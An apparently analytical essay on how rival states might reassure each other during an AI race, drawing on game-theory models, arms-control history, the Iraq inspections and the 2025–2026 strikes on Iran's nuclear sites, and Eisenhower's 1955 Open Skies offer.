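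Even an honest signal of restraint can fail to reassure a rival, because the state's intentions may later change. In the model, the rival holds back only if the chance that a restrained state later turns aggressive is no more than the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. With the earlier figures of 12 and 100, that limit is 12 percent, and the chance could easily exceed it over two or three changes of government. A penalty larger than any leader's gain from domination would avoid this problem, since it would also deter an aggressive successor.

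Patell and Guest consider reducible costs more promising. The United States could deposit something valuable with a third party and would lose it if it broke its word. If it got the deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to break its word. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing AI chips, which the United States could leave in another country indefinitely and still use remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival.

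The deposit might still be too small to matter to a country that AI had made very rich. The United States might take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time to be sure of success. Chips abroad may also be more exposed to other countries' weapons, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's facilities in the Gulf showed.

### Removing the option to dominate

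A state could go further and make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Its AI systems might lack the abilities needed to dominate others, or might have them but refuse to use them even on the government's orders. A rival certain of this would no longer need to fear the state's intentions.

The technology for such a guarantee does not exist. Developers can't make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with the model weights can cheaply undo the training that produces refusals. The rival would also have to be sure that the state was not hiding other systems. An AI system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that led to them, or help build a successor without the restriction.

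Each generation of AI could be required to pass the restriction on to the next, but a restriction designed to be permanent would make it harder to change an AI system's goals, which people may need to do to prevent accidents. Someone could also use the same technique to lock in malicious goals.

Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. The owner would have an incentive to fake an attack, and the enemy would have an incentive to hide a real one. A simpler restriction, such as preventing a missile from working inside a certain country's airspace, would be easier to agree on because the missile would only need to detect its own location.

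For the near future they propose a combination of weaker measures:

- appointing officials with a record of restraint
- writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave
- giving Congress fuller information about secret weapons programs that draw on AI
- requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike

They accept that new rules for AI-derived weapons could backfire by suggesting to a rival that such weapons were close.

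Weak measures may be enough to reassure an uncertain rival. Suppose that a restrained government would take each measure with a probability of 80 percent and an aggressive one with a probability of 50 percent, and that the measures are independent evidence. A rival that starts with a 50 percent estimate of hostile intent lowers it to 38 percent after one measure, 28 percent after two and 13 percent after four. In the earlier example, a rival that also doubted whether the United States could get a decisive advantage needed the estimate to fall below about 29 percent, so two measures would be enough. A rival with no such doubts needed it to fall below 17 percent, which would take four. In practice the measures would not be fully independent, since a government bent on deception would probably adopt several at once.

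### Building trust in steps

The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a model in which two states that distrust each other begin by cooperating on something small. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes the model and tests it in a laboratory.

Each state is either peaceful or aggressive and doesn't know which the other is. In each of two rounds, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or compete. If both compete, each gets 0. A state that cooperates while the other competes gets −1. A peaceful state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperating partner. For an aggressive state, these two payoffs are reversed.

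Suppose each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is peaceful. With these payoffs, a peaceful state would cooperate in a single round only if it thought the chance was at least even. But a first round with the right stakes can create trust for a second. The next table gives each state's expected total payoff over both rounds. It assumes that other peaceful states cooperate in the first round, that aggressive states don't, and that cooperating then earns a peaceful partner's trust in the second.

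| First-round stakes, as a multiple of the second | Peaceful state cooperates first | Peaceful state competes first | Aggressive state cooperates first | Aggressive state competes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

At low stakes, the aggressive state does better by pretending to be peaceful and then exploiting its partner in the second round. At high stakes, even the peaceful state won't risk cooperating. At intermediate stakes, the peaceful state cooperates and the aggressive one competes, so each state's choice reveals its type.

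Kydd concluded that peaceful states can always find a suitable first step, however deep their mistrust. In this example, the first-round stakes can be anywhere from two thirds of the second-round stakes to twice as large. But if each state sees only a one-in-ten chance that the other is peaceful, the range shrinks to between a fifth and a quarter of the second-round stakes. A suitable step still exists, but a real government would struggle to measure the stakes that precisely.

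As a first step, exchanging routine safety results might involve too little risk to prove anything, and handing over model weights might be too dangerous. Allowing a visit to one important data center might fall between the two. Proceeding step by step also takes time, and a rival that expects AI to improve itself very quickly may not think it has enough.

### Do people believe assurances?

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play Kydd's game for money. They varied the first-round stakes and the stated chance of meeting a peaceful partner, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. After the first round, players guessed what kind of partner they had.

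The basic mechanism worked. Peaceful players accounted for less than 60 percent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest, and players grew more trusting after a cooperative signal sent at higher stakes. Pairs of peaceful players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were in the middle of the range.

But peaceful pairs cooperated much less often than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, it predicts that every peaceful pair will cooperate in the second round. With all levels of trust taken together, the highest rate was just over 40 percent. With high initial trust, the rate peaked at 54 percent. With low trust and middling stakes, peaceful pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time.

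Part of the reason was excessive suspicion. When cooperating would have been the better choice, peaceful players still competed in the first round 43 percent of the time. Those who competed guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated. Experienced officials might do better than students, but they would have to judge real weapons and governments without anyone telling them the odds.

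Real governments face difficulties that Kydd's model leaves out, and Yoder argues that these make reassurance harder than convincing a rival that one is willing to fight. One is the power-shift problem. Honest signals can also be dangerous for peaceful states, since a country that limits its forces to calm one rival may expose itself to another. And a rival may not know the aim behind an action. China's claims in the South China Sea, for example, could reflect national identity, interest in natural resources or a plan to control trade routes, and these matter to the United States to very different degrees.

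Yoder thinks the rival can make friendly behavior better evidence of a rising state's intentions by opposing that state to a limited degree whatever it does, because an aggressive state then gains less by pretending to be friendly. In the worked example, this would reduce the 30 that the aggressive state gains from being left alone. It would also do some harm to states that were peaceful all along.

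Experiments on public promises give mixed results. Yoder cites studies in which breaking an assurance brought a smaller political penalty than backing down from a threat, or none at all. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that such penalties can make assurances credible. But Takei's experiment concerns ordinary international politics, where a government that breaks its word still has to deal with the countries it deceived.

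## How disclosed information helps an attacker

Inspections can convince a rival where promises fail, but what an inspector learns about a program may also help someone attack it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency-security tradeoff and argue that it is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arms races leave both sides poorer. In the rule used earlier, inspection can lower q, the rival's estimate of the threat, while raising s, the chance that an attack would succeed. The tradeoff is severe when no amount of inspection lowers q enough without raising s too much.

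### Two requirements for a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly build new weapons, and its rival could respond with a costly action such as an attack, a coup plot or its own arms buildup. In each round, the two bargain over disputed goods, and the state that could arm decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest in weapons. An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ, in which case everyone soon knows. If it fails, the rival notices the attempt with probability τ. Spies and satellites alone give the rival some chance of noticing, and monitors raise that chance.

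A deal has to meet a transparency requirement, which is that cheating must not pay. Leaving out a small discount for delay, this means

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × P ≥ λ × G − k

The term in brackets is the chance that cheating is discovered. P is the value that peace saves, which is therefore the most the rival can offer as a reward for honesty. G is how much better off the state would be with the weapons than if the rival caught and punished it.

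A deal also has to meet a security requirement, which is that neither side does better by breaking it openly:

W + X ≤ T

W is what the rival can expect from attacking a state it has inspected. X is what that state can expect if it expels the monitors and starts to arm, and T is the total value of peace to both. If W and X add up to more than T, no division of T will satisfy both sides. Closer monitoring makes cheating less attractive by raising τ, but it may also raise W.

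The requirements can conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that T is 100. Attacking an uninspected state would be worth 60 to the rival and leave that state with 20, so peace saves the remaining 20. New weapons would be worth 90 to the state. Each attempt to build them reduces its payoff by 1 and has a 20 percent chance of success. To deter cheating, the rival must notice at least 56 percent of failed attempts, but its own spies notice only 10 percent. X is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 20 − 1 = 33, so the deal is safe only while W is 67 or less.

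| How much inspection helps an attacker | Detection needed to deter cheating | Detection the inspected state can safely allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | At least 56% | Any level | Deal |
| A little | At least 63% | Up to 80% | Deal |
| A lot | At least 72% | Up to 45% | No deal |

"A little" means that every extra 10 percentage points of detection lowers what the inspected state could expect from a conflict by 1 point and raises what its rival could expect by the same amount. "A lot" means a shift of 2 points. The level of detection needed also rises, because inspection weakens the state and so gives it more to gain from arming.

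If inspection revealed nothing useful to an attacker, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman admit that this is counterintuitive. They reason that a rival with perfect monitoring would see any arming as soon as it began and could respond just as it would have without a deal. The rival would therefore risk nothing by agreeing, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

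The model also weakens the case for treating secrecy as evidence of guilt. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman prove that a state without a deal keeps monitors out even when its rival already knows that it is arming. The state refuses only because openness would put it at a disadvantage in a fight, and an innocent state has the same reason to refuse.

The severity of the tradeoff depends partly on what the inspectors have to check. Plants that make the material for nuclear bombs are large, slow and few. Turning that material into a bomb is a small job that engineers could do at any of a country's military bases, so checking for it would mean opening all of them. The severity also depends on what else is at the site. Inspections reveal little if the sites belong to civilian firms and the press already reports on most of the state's affairs, but far more if the same work goes on inside the army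 or security services.

### Evidence from earlier arms talks

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on interwar negotiations, several Cold War negotiations and the dispute over Iraq's weapons. If they are right, states will agree to limit weapons that a rival can count from outside, accept inspectors only where inspections expose little else, and otherwise fail to agree.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s capped large warships without any inspections, since spies and newspapers could follow a battleship that took years to build in the open. Talks on armies and aircraft failed. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so nobody could enforce a limit without sending inspectors into factories and depots, and Britain refused to admit them. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover stocks of war material that had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Ministers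 also worried that inspections would show France, a friendly country, how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth. AI chips resemble the aircraft factories more than the battleships, because the same chips serve civilian and military users.

During the Cold War, talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites had made it much easier for each side to count the other's launchers. Satellites could not track mobile missiles, so the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. It dropped the idea when American officials concluded that they could not let Soviet inspectors into American factories on those terms. In 1987 the two sides agreed to ban land-based intermediate-range missiles, after finding a narrower kind of inspection that protected other secrets. By then, Soviet leaders had also decided that inspectors would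 embarrass their military more than endanger it.

These cases fit the theory well, though a government can always cite spying as an excuse for rejecting limits it dislikes for other reasons. The British evidence is hard to dismiss as an excuse because it comes from ministers' internal papers, which were not written for foreign readers. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though the tradeoff may have caused only part of that spending.

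### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to inspect the country. According to The New York Review of Books, both sides apparently expected the process to take only a few months. The Council's members did not understand how much the weapons mattered to Saddam Hussein, and Saddam was confident he could fool the inspectors.

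Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq came very close to building a nuclear weapon without the United States learning how far the program had advanced. For years afterward, Iraq hid parts of that program and most of its biological weapons program. The outside world learned the full extent only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 after a family quarrel. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. By then the United States had good reason not to treat an empty building as evidence that Iraq had disarmed.

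Iraq also had good reason to fear the inspectors. The CIA placed its own people in inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to coordinate with Iraqis who were plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that hid the weapons programs was also responsible for his personal safety. On captured recordings of his meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind.

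Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq still had weapons. *Disarming Iraq*, written before the invasion by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organization, accused Iraq of systematic "denial, duplicity, and deception" and called for inspections "anytime-anyplace". The accusation was fair for the early 1990s. By 1998, however, Iraq was hiding the arrangements that kept its leader alive, and to outsiders this looked the same as hiding weapons.

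In the autumn of 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM. The inspectors left in December, and American and British forces then bombed the country for four days. They struck suspected weapons sites and facilities of the security organizations that protected Saddam, which inspectors had been trying to enter. A few weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover for eavesdropping on Iraqi security forces. The public record does not show how much the inspections influenced the choice of targets. After the bombing, Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years.

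A popular explanation for Saddam's behavior is that he was bluffing. *Beware of Dog*, a student journal article, draws on his FBI interrogations after his capture to argue that he may have wanted Iran and other enemies to believe he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this, citing research that found no evidence for such a strategy and ample evidence against it. Saddam did tell his FBI interrogator that he worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. He thought inspectors would have shown the Iranians where they could do the most damage. His statement is consistent with bluffing, but also with a simple fear that inspections would help an attacker.

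Under threat of invasion, Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002. On December 7 it delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages, which correctly stated that it had no banned weapons. But much of the material was old, and the declaration didn't fully account for what Iraq had destroyed, so American officials treated it as another deception. US intelligence agencies had largely presumed that Iraq had banned weapons, and they thought it was so good at hiding things that they should expect a lack of evidence. In March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, reported no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program, but the invasion began that month.

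Iraq came under attack both when it kept inspectors out and when it let them in. Ambiguity about its weapons kept American suspicions high, and by the time Iraq admitted inspectors, Washington no longer believed what they could show. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not also risked helping an attacker, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive ones and there would have been no war. That claim is too confident, because Congress had made the overthrow of Saddam official American policy in 1998, and it is far from clear that even a fully transparent Iraq would have avoided war.

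### The strikes on Iran's declared sites

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined in on June 22. Most of the nuclear sites they hit were ones Iran had declared and inspectors had recently visited. The dates below come from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), and the damage assessments are based on satellite images.

| Site | Last IAEA visit before the strikes | Effect of the strikes |
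|---|---|---|
| Natanz pilot enrichment plant | June 11 | Part above ground destroyed, underground part extensively damaged |
| Fordow enrichment plant | June 10 | Probably very significant damage |
| Isfahan fuel plate plant | June 9 | Damaged |
| Natanz main enrichment plant | May 27 | Extensively damaged |
| Isfahan uranium conversion plant | May 21 | Damaged |
| Khondab research reactor (unfinished) | May 14 | Hit |
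| New Isfahan enrichment plant | None | Unknown |

The strikes also damaged two other declared plants at Isfahan. They hit two centrifuge workshops, at Karaj and in Tehran, that the IAEA had monitored under the 2015 nuclear agreement until Iran ended that access in 2021. Iran declared the new Isfahan enrichment plant on June 12. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started first.

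Declaring a site did not by itself make it a target. By 2026 Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities, and according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the June 2025 attacks left 13 of them untouched, including the Bushehr power plant and the Tehran research reactor. Israel and the United States concentrated on facilities that enriched uranium or supported enrichment.

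### Did inspections help the attackers?

Inspections can help an attacker locate a site, learn what is inside it, or justify an attack, and Iranian officials have alleged all three. *Iranian official accuses IAEA of tipping Israel off about nuclear sites* (2025) quotes a speech in which Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that Israel had hit the exact room in a fuel plant that the IAEA had helped to equip. He argued that only misuse of IAEA information could explain such precision. Iranian sources told the news agency Fars that confidential Iranian letters to the IAEA had reached Israel, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*.

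IAEA head Rafael Grossi called such claims "lies". He said the sites, and much of what went on inside them, were already well known (The Jerusalem Post, 2025). He is right about the locations of the most important targets. An Iranian opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002, and American, British and French leaders revealed Fordow in 2009.

It is harder to judge whether details of a site's interior help an attacker. After visiting Fordow on May 14, 2025, two IAEA inspectors took some pages of Iran's design information to Vienna instead of leaving them at the site. The pages described part of the interior, and the agency returned them on May 26, less than three weeks before the war. Iran later accused the inspectors of breaking the safeguards agreement and barred them. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) expresses regret for the mistake but maintains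 that the pages contained nothing that compromised Fordow's security and that nobody breached confidentiality.

No public evidence shows that Israel saw those pages or any other confidential inspection data. Eslami's argument from precision is weak because Israel clearly had other excellent sources. Its agents stole much of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018, and in June 2025 it killed military commanders and leading physicists, whose movements nuclear inspectors do not record. But spies who had obtained inspection data would be very unlikely to reveal it, so the lack of public evidence does not rule this out.

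The charge that inspections provided a justification for the attack rests on public events. On June 12, the day before the attack, the IAEA's board passed a resolution finding Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Grossi had helped bring about both the resolution and the strikes, according to Iran International's *Iran accuses IAEA chief of enabling strikes on nuclear sites* (2025). Grossi had already rejected a similar Iranian accusation during the bombing, saying that his warnings "could never be conceived as a justification" for war (Stickings 2025). Darya Dolzikova points out in RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* that Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for attacking, and that the IAEA had found "no credible indication" of an ongoing, undeclared weapons program.

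Inspections may have mattered more for what they confirmed about Iran's stockpile. The IAEA estimated that by June 13 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Iran is the only country without nuclear weapons to have made such material. Accurate figures like these could only strengthen a rival's fear. But Iran had restricted inspections since 2021 and left old questions about undeclared material unanswered, so inspections could not assure its enemies that the known stockpile was all it had.

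RUSI's Dolzikova doubts that even full transparency would have prevented the strikes. She fears that other governments will conclude that openness does not protect them and may show an enemy what to hit. Israel had already bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, which was also under IAEA safeguards.

### Inspections after the strikes

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and on July 2 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In September the IAEA and Iran signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran ended the agreement on November 20, the day the IAEA's board passed a new resolution demanding more information. Iran did allow visits to undamaged facilities. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited each one at least once, except an unfinished power plant, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

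The bombed sites stayed closed to inspectors. On February 2, 2026, Iran wrote to the IAEA that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Four days later the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and asked to inspect them. Iran refused. Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran on February 17 and 26. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked again. By April Natanz had suffered further damage, and Iran had reported several attacks on the site of the Bushehr power plant, the one place that inspectors have visited regularly since.

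In August Eslami said that inspectors could not enter damaged sites until there was an approved protocol for wartime inspections, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). By November the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about the new Isfahan plant, and told its members that it knew neither the plant's exact location nor whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). On November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that holding Iran responsible amounted to blaming the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited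 IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

The legal position favors the IAEA, which maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances. But Iran's fear is at least partly real. On the day the war began, Iran told the agency that it would take special measures to protect its nuclear material, and Grossi replied that it had to declare any transfer. Disclosing where the uranium is now would help to show that Iran is not making it into bombs, but it would also reveal a target to two countries that have bombed Iran twice. Similarly, a full report on the damaged plants would reassure the agency but let the attackers see what they had missed. Iran may also have something to hide, and outsiders cannot tell from its refusal which motive is stronger.

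Secrecy has not protected Iran either. It had kept inspectors away from the bombed sites for eight months when the second war began.

### What would help someone attack an AI program

A rival planning to attack an AI program gains more from knowing what the program depends on than from knowing what it has achieved. The most dangerous facts concern single points of failure, meaning equipment, buildings or connections that the rest of the program needs and that nobody could quickly replace. Details of the power supply matter because a data center can't run without electricity. The names and locations of the few people whose knowledge the program can't do without also matter, as the killing of Iran's nuclear physicists shows. An attacker who knew what backups the program had could judge whether the damage would last.

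A country's total stock of AI chips is much less useful to an attacker than details about individual sites. But if a government breaks the total down by site to make it believable, it also shows which sites matter most. Facts that seem harmless separately can become dangerous when a rival combines them.

By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, the tradeoff between transparency and security should be milder where private firms run the data centers and journalists already report on them, because an inspector would reveal little about their location that a rival doesn't already know. It becomes more severe if a data center also serves the armed forces, because an inspector checking a training run might learn about military work. Governments that move their most advanced AI projects onto secure military sites would therefore make those projects harder to inspect safely.

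Better sensors could ease the tradeoff or worsen it. Coe and Vaynman expect them to ease it where they allow a rival to check an agreement from outside, as satellites did for missile silos. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman considers the danger that technology which improves monitoring also improves espionage. Suppose that in the earlier numerical example, an old inspection method detects 50 percent of cheating, which is not enough, and raises the value of an attack from 60 to 62, which is safely below the limit of 67. A new sensor detects 80 percent, which is enough, but it also reveals so much else that the value of an attack rises to 70. The inspected state would then have to refuse the new sensor.

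A sensor avoids this problem only if it helps inspectors answer their question more than it exposes everything else. For example, a detailed record of a data center's electricity use might help show that nobody was training a large model there, but it would also contain information about the site's power supply. A state also cannot take back a disclosure, and a rival that can make little use of a set of records today may be able to learn much more from them in a few years, when it has better software and other data to compare them with.

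## The Open Skies offer of 1955 and the Soviet case for secrecy

On July 21, 1955, at a summit conference in Geneva, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to let the Soviet Union photograph all of the United States from the air if American aircraft could do the same over Soviet territory. He also proposed that the two governments give each other a complete blueprint of their military establishments. Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, said that the exchange would guard both countries against a great surprise attack and would be only a beginning.

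The Soviet Union refused the plan, which soon became known as Open Skies. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s largely to protect its leader's life, whereas the Soviet leaders of 1955 were hiding how much weaker their country was than the United States. A state hiding such weakness may have good reason to refuse an honest exchange of information even if it plans no aggression.

### An offer with several purposes

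The plan came from a panel of experts that Nelson Rockefeller, then a special assistant to the president, brought together in June 1955 at the Quantico marine base in Virginia. Boulden (1990) explains in *Open Skies* that the panel believed the United States was ahead in most kinds of military power but risked losing that lead within five years. It wanted a proposal that would test whether the Soviet leaders were serious about disarmament. If they were not, the United States could begin a major military spending program to stay ahead.

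Inspection was a convenient test because no arms agreement would be of much use without it. Max Millikan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested aerial inspection to the panel after hearing it discussed at a meeting in Cambridge. The panel recommended that the two countries inspect each other's military sites before agreeing to any limits, to learn what kind of control was feasible. It also proposed a convention that would let aircraft of any nationality fly over any country for peaceful purposes.

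American diplomats had been suggesting aerial inspection since 1945 as a way to verify limits on weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956), Eisenhower gave the idea far more publicity and a new purpose, guarding against surprise attack.

Eisenhower's advisers needed some persuading. Lieutenant Colonel P. J. Corso complained in a staff memo, *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel* (1955), that unrealistic proposals cancelled out most of the panel's good points. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried that the United States might make an offer for its immediate effect and regret it later. He seems to have had fewer doubts about the method itself. Goodpaster (1955), in *Memorandum of a Meeting With the President, President's Villa, Geneva*, reports that Dulles told Eisenhower on July 16 that "photographic inspection" looked very promising.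 On July 20 Dulles also agreed to a public offer, because he thought it combined drama and substance with no risk to the United States. Apart from a few hints, Eisenhower's circle kept the plan secret from the rest of the American delegation and from Britain and France.

The fear of surprise attack was real. *Ike and his Spies in the Sky* (Haight 2009) reports that Eisenhower told the heads of the armed services in late 1954 that an enemy with nuclear weapons could knock out the United States within 30 days. But Soviet acceptance of the offer would also have opened up a country American intelligence knew little about, and a refusal would make good propaganda. A second study group met at Quantico later in 1955, and its report, which is in the CIA's released files, recommended constant pressure on the Soviet bloc to expose "the insincerity of their intentions".

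The offer was therefore weak evidence of peaceful intentions. The absence of risk had won Dulles over, but it also meant that a United States planning an attack would have lost nothing by proposing Open Skies. It would have gained more from the photographs than a peaceful United States, because it could have used them to choose targets.

### The Soviet replies

The day before the offer, Eisenhower sounded out Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defense minister, over lunch. The two had known each other since they worked together in occupied Germany. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Luncheon* (1955), Eisenhower admitted that either country could hide five hundred atomic bombs where no inspector would find them, but he thought nobody could hide airfields, long-range bombers or missile factories. Zhukov agreed in principle and said that inspection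 of such large installations would be "entirely possible" in the Soviet Union.

Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, responded mildly to the offer. Eisenhower later wrote that Bulganin had seen real merit in it and promised to study it sympathetically. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* reports only his general remark that the leaders' frank statements would help with disarmament. The difference between the accounts hardly matters, because the decision lay with Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Communist Party.

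Khrushchev gave his answer at the buffet after the session. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, described it as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev was polite and said he believed Eisenhower was sincere. But he thought overflights would merely let both countries' intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, while armaments stayed as they were or even grew. Zhukov now sided with Khrushchev. Eisenhower reminded Zhukov that during the war he would have paid a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of enemy positions. The two Soviet leaders replied that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower said the same knowledge would reassure both sides in peacetime.

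The American offer and the Soviet objection both had merit. A photograph of an airfield can show that its bombers are not preparing to take off, but it can also show an enemy where to bomb. Eisenhower recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev called the plan "a bald espionage plot".

In early August Bulganin gave a more public answer to the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament. Both countries were so vast, he said, that they could hide anything they wished from aerial photography. This objection can be reconciled with the charge of espionage because, as Eisenhower himself had remarked to Zhukov, aerial photographs would reveal airfields, which an attacker would want to destroy first, but not stockpiles of bombs, which an inspector would most want to count. Jules Moch, the French delegate to the United Nations disarmament talks, later added that they would miss well-camouflaged rocket-launching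 platforms. The plan could therefore expose Soviet targets without establishing how many nuclear weapons the country had.

Bulganin also complained that the plan covered only American and Soviet territory, which left out the overseas bases from which American bombers could reach the Soviet Union. Later in August, the United States offered to include both countries' overseas bases. In September, Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower that the flights should also cover the forces and bases on other countries' territory, and that all states should submit their military information to an international organization.

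The United States detailed its plan at a session of the UN disarmament subcommittee that began on August 29. Each side would list its forces, their command structure and its military plants, with locations, and observers would check the lists on the spot. The two sides would exchange similar kinds of information at the same time, following a timetable. Each country would fly its own aircraft, with a representative of the host country on every flight. The plan also adopted a Soviet proposal from May to station observers on the ground at key points. These rules would have prevented either side from taking information without giving any, but the Soviet Union would still have had far more to reveal.

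The strongest public Soviet objection was that Open Skies included no disarmament. In 1952 the United States had suggested limiting American, Soviet and Chinese forces to between 1 and 1.5 million men each, expecting the Communist countries to refuse, but the Soviet Union accepted in May 1955. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which spoke for supporters of American air power, admitted that such a limit would have forced the United States to abandon its overseas bases or leave them almost empty, so Washington shelved the proposal. Two days after the Open Skies speech, Zhukov asked Eisenhower what he thought of the Soviet plan, and Eisenhower preferred not to comment, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation at the President's Villa, Geneva* (1955). Soviet diplomats later accused the United States of wanting "control without disarmament". This was a fair description of the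 American position, and the British and French governments partly agreed with it.

In the fall Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov said his government could consider aerial photography in the final stage of an agreement to reduce armaments and ban atomic weapons, a stage neither side expected to reach. In December the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to endorse further work on Open Skies, with the Soviet bloc opposed. By then Soviet officials were saying the flights would help the US Air Force identify targets.

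In 1956 the United States made a smaller proposal, a trial zone of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles that would contain a naval installation, an air force unit and an army unit but nothing sensitive. That summer it also stopped insisting that photography come before any disarmament. Neither concession persuaded the Soviet Union, whose delegate Andrei Gromyko spoke of "notorious photo-reconnaissance flights". Air & Space Forces Magazine blamed American publicity, which showed how badly the United States wanted the flights and so encouraged the Soviet Union to demand more in return.

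### What secrecy protected

Open Skies offered both countries the same rights, but the exchange was unequal. Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out that anyone could photograph almost all of the United States by hiring a private plane, and Soviet agents had presumably done so. American photographs of the Soviet Union were patchy because reconnaissance planes could not fly far past the border without risking attack by Soviet defenses. The magazine guessed that Soviet leaders also wanted to hide their forced-labor camps, which would have been visible from the air.

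American officials knew that inspectors gather intelligence. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 CIA report that said more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room to conceal weapons but would expose more American secrets. To protect those secrets, the report recommended limiting inspections, even though nothing else could confirm that the Soviet Union was keeping an agreement. A 1958 American study of surprise attack, available from the National Security Archive, a research institute, includes a CIA annex on the intelligence value of inspection agreements. Khrushchev's charge of espionage was therefore at least partly right, whatever Eisenhower intended.

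In *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass*, an essay of the late 1990s, Khrushchev's son Sergei writes that his father feared overflights would show the Americans how much weaker the Soviet Union was, and that this might prompt them to launch a preventive strike. His father did not object to overflights as such. By Sergei's figures, the Soviet Union had 426 nuclear warheads in 1956, and the United States had about eleven times as many. The only nuclear-armed ballistic missile the Soviet Union was then producing could not reach the United States.

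This is a secondhand account by a loyal son, written more than forty years later, and it makes his father's secrecy look defensive. But Khrushchev used the same reasoning in public at the time. The CIA study *Khrushchev on Nuclear Strategy* (Gallagher and Southard, 1960) reprints a speech of February 1959 in which he warned that a state might be tempted to start a war if it thought its adversary could not strike back at its territory. The speech shows that he understood the danger of looking weak, but it does not prove that he was privately afraid, because he was trying to convince the Americans that he could strike back. Coe and Vaynman add that the Soviet Union told the UN in 1959 that inspections, though necessary, would reveal information that harmed a country's security. They also note that records of internal Soviet discussions are harder to find than American ones. How much each motive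 counted in July 1955 therefore has to be inferred.

The fear had some basis. Some American officers had argued for preventive war in the early 1950s, although Eisenhower rejected it. The Quantico panel also started from the belief that the American lead might not last, a belief that can tempt a government to strike early. The panel recommended an arms buildup in that event, not an attack, but Soviet leaders could not be sure that a later president would stop there.

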